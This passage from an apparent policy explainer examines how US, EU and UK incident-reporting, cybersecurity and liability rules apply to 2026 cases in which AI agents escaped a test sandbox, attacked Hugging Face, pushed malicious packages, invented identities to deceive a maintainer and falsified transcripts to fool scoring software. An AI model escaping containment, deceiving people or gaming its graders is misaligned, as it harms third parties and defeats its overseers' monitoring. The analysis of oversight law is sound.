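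Large developers also have to register with the state, which opened its portal in November. The attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In both states, the penalty clauses name only large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would not face these fines for failing to report it.

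### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then assess and reduce such risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

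A code of practice fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025. The code names loss of control as one of the risks that signatories must assess, and sets deadlines for a first report once a company knows that its model was involved in a serious incident:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
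|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code also requires a company to decide in advance who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out. Doing so might have helped at OpenAI, where different teams each knew part of what the agents were doing.

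### The White House Accord and the Manchester Compact

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors will check against are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

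Outside auditors could look for the problems that earlier incidents exposed, such as shared credentials and unmonitored test systems. But missing a voluntary deadline does not break the law, unless the company has also misled the public about its conduct.

In a speech on November 30, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No government has duties under it yet, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

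### Cloud providers, software makers and registries

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks must do for their own customers, and to report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal left out American customers, and it wouldn't detect an agent that uses an account its operator opened honestly or one that takes over a customer's machine, as OpenAI's agents did at Modal.

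The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. From December 11, 2027, they must design products securely, list each product's components and supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw in a product or that a severe incident has affected its security. Severe incidents include those that could put malicious code on customers' machines, so a hijacked update channel would count. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

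Under the Act, a flaw is actively exploited when a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI agent trying to pass a test is a malicious actor, though a sensible regulator would want the flaw reported either way.

The Act mostly spares open-source software. Volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose have no duties, and foundations that support commercially important projects have light duties and face no fines. Hosting a package doesn't by itself make a registry responsible for it. PyPI removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour because its operators had chosen to build that protection. In 2024, the Open Source Security Foundation and CISA published security levels for registries, but these are also voluntary. Heavier duties could easily backfire, since unpaid maintainers can give up their projects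 rather than take on a legal burden.

### Would anyone have had to report the July incidents?

The table counts each deadline from July 20, when OpenAI traced the break-in to its own tests, as if the rule had applied.

| Rule | Did OpenAI have to report? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---:|
| New York's RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | Department of Financial Services | July 23 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Disputed | AI Office | July 25 under the code |
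| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | Office of Emergency Services | August 4 |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the category for deception could still apply.

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the deception category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that a hacking test was not "designed to elicit" an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the attack had caused limited financial harm and no injuries. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives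 a simpler explanation, that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and the exclusion doesn't apply to the other three categories.

METR's later finding that agents falsified parts of their transcripts strengthens the case for deception. But the agents were trying to fool the software they expected to score their work, and it is debatable whether scoring software counts as "controls or monitoring".

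In the AISI incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a software maintainer, but SB 53 covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer. Any duty to report would have fallen on Anthropic, because AISI didn't train the model. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it discovered the activity, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

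In Europe, the argument is partly about which models the EU AI Act covers. The Act applies to models that a company has placed on the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part, which gives the Commission a stronger case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) is more doubtful that OpenAI had a duty to report the incident, although it did so. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no report on the RubyGems uploads.

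The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. It did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

OpenAI's public statement on July 21 came before every deadline in the table, so faster reporting after discovery would have changed little. Requiring a report for an earlier event might have mattered more. OpenAI's staff learned on June 27 that agents were using the package store to reach other machines. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of a loss of containment, even without injury, it would have been due by June 30, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The report wouldn't have closed the security hole, but a senior employee would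 probably have had to read it before signing it.

### Who is liable when nobody intended an intrusion?

Criminal law is hard to apply to these cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff intended to run a hacking test, and there is no evidence that any of them meant to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion would probably violate the act if a foreign state had carried it out.

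Civil law can instead hold a company liable for carelessness. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which requires proof that the company meant its agents to attack anyone. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and ignored earlier signs of escape. It also accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has published a detailed report and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

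The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew about them, so these incidents were probably not "loss of control" as the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Eighty violations would cost $200,000. If a court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, the total would be $44 million, though that reading seems hard to justify.

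Victims have fewer options under the new AI laws. New York's law gives them no right to sue for violations, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. Victims can still sue for negligence. Europe's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of fault. But only individuals can claim compensation under them, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't.

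### Independent investigations

A lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to hand over documents, but suing is a slow way to learn why a model attacked someone. In July, METR called for AI companies to log every serious case of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents across four companies.

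According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, developers would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

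METR's own inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this, partly because OpenAI had already deactivated the main model. Deactivating it was a sensible precaution, but the case shows why an investigation needs rules about keeping a secured copy of the model.

No law in force in the United States gives outside investigators this access. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. An annual audit might have found the shared credential but might not have explained the agents' behaviour. Arnold and Llerena favour giving regulators investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance every question an unfamiliar incident will raise.

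### Cost, secrecy and duplicated reports

The objection that reporting is too burdensome is weak against the present American laws. California's form has fields for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The objection is stronger against the broader reporting that Arnold and Llerena want, because it would take responders' time while they are still removing an intruder. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the emergency is over. They also warn that a duty to report risk assessments can discourage companies from doing them carefully, unless the law sets a minimum standard.

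California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, partly because a detailed report could help attackers. California will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. With so few frontier developers, a summary may have to be very vague to hide which company it describes. Secrecy can also weaken security. Hugging Face's public announcement reached OpenAI, but a confidential report to a state office might never have done so.

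Duplicate reporting will increase in January, when a company with an incident like July's could owe reports to New York, the AI Office and California, each on a different deadline. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that this is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law instead of a patchwork of state laws. Both states let a developer comply by following a federal reporting standard that the state has recognised as at least equivalent, though New York still requires a copy of the report.

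Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that, until such a standard exists, states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More states would get the information without companies having to write anything more, but each state would still set its own deadline.
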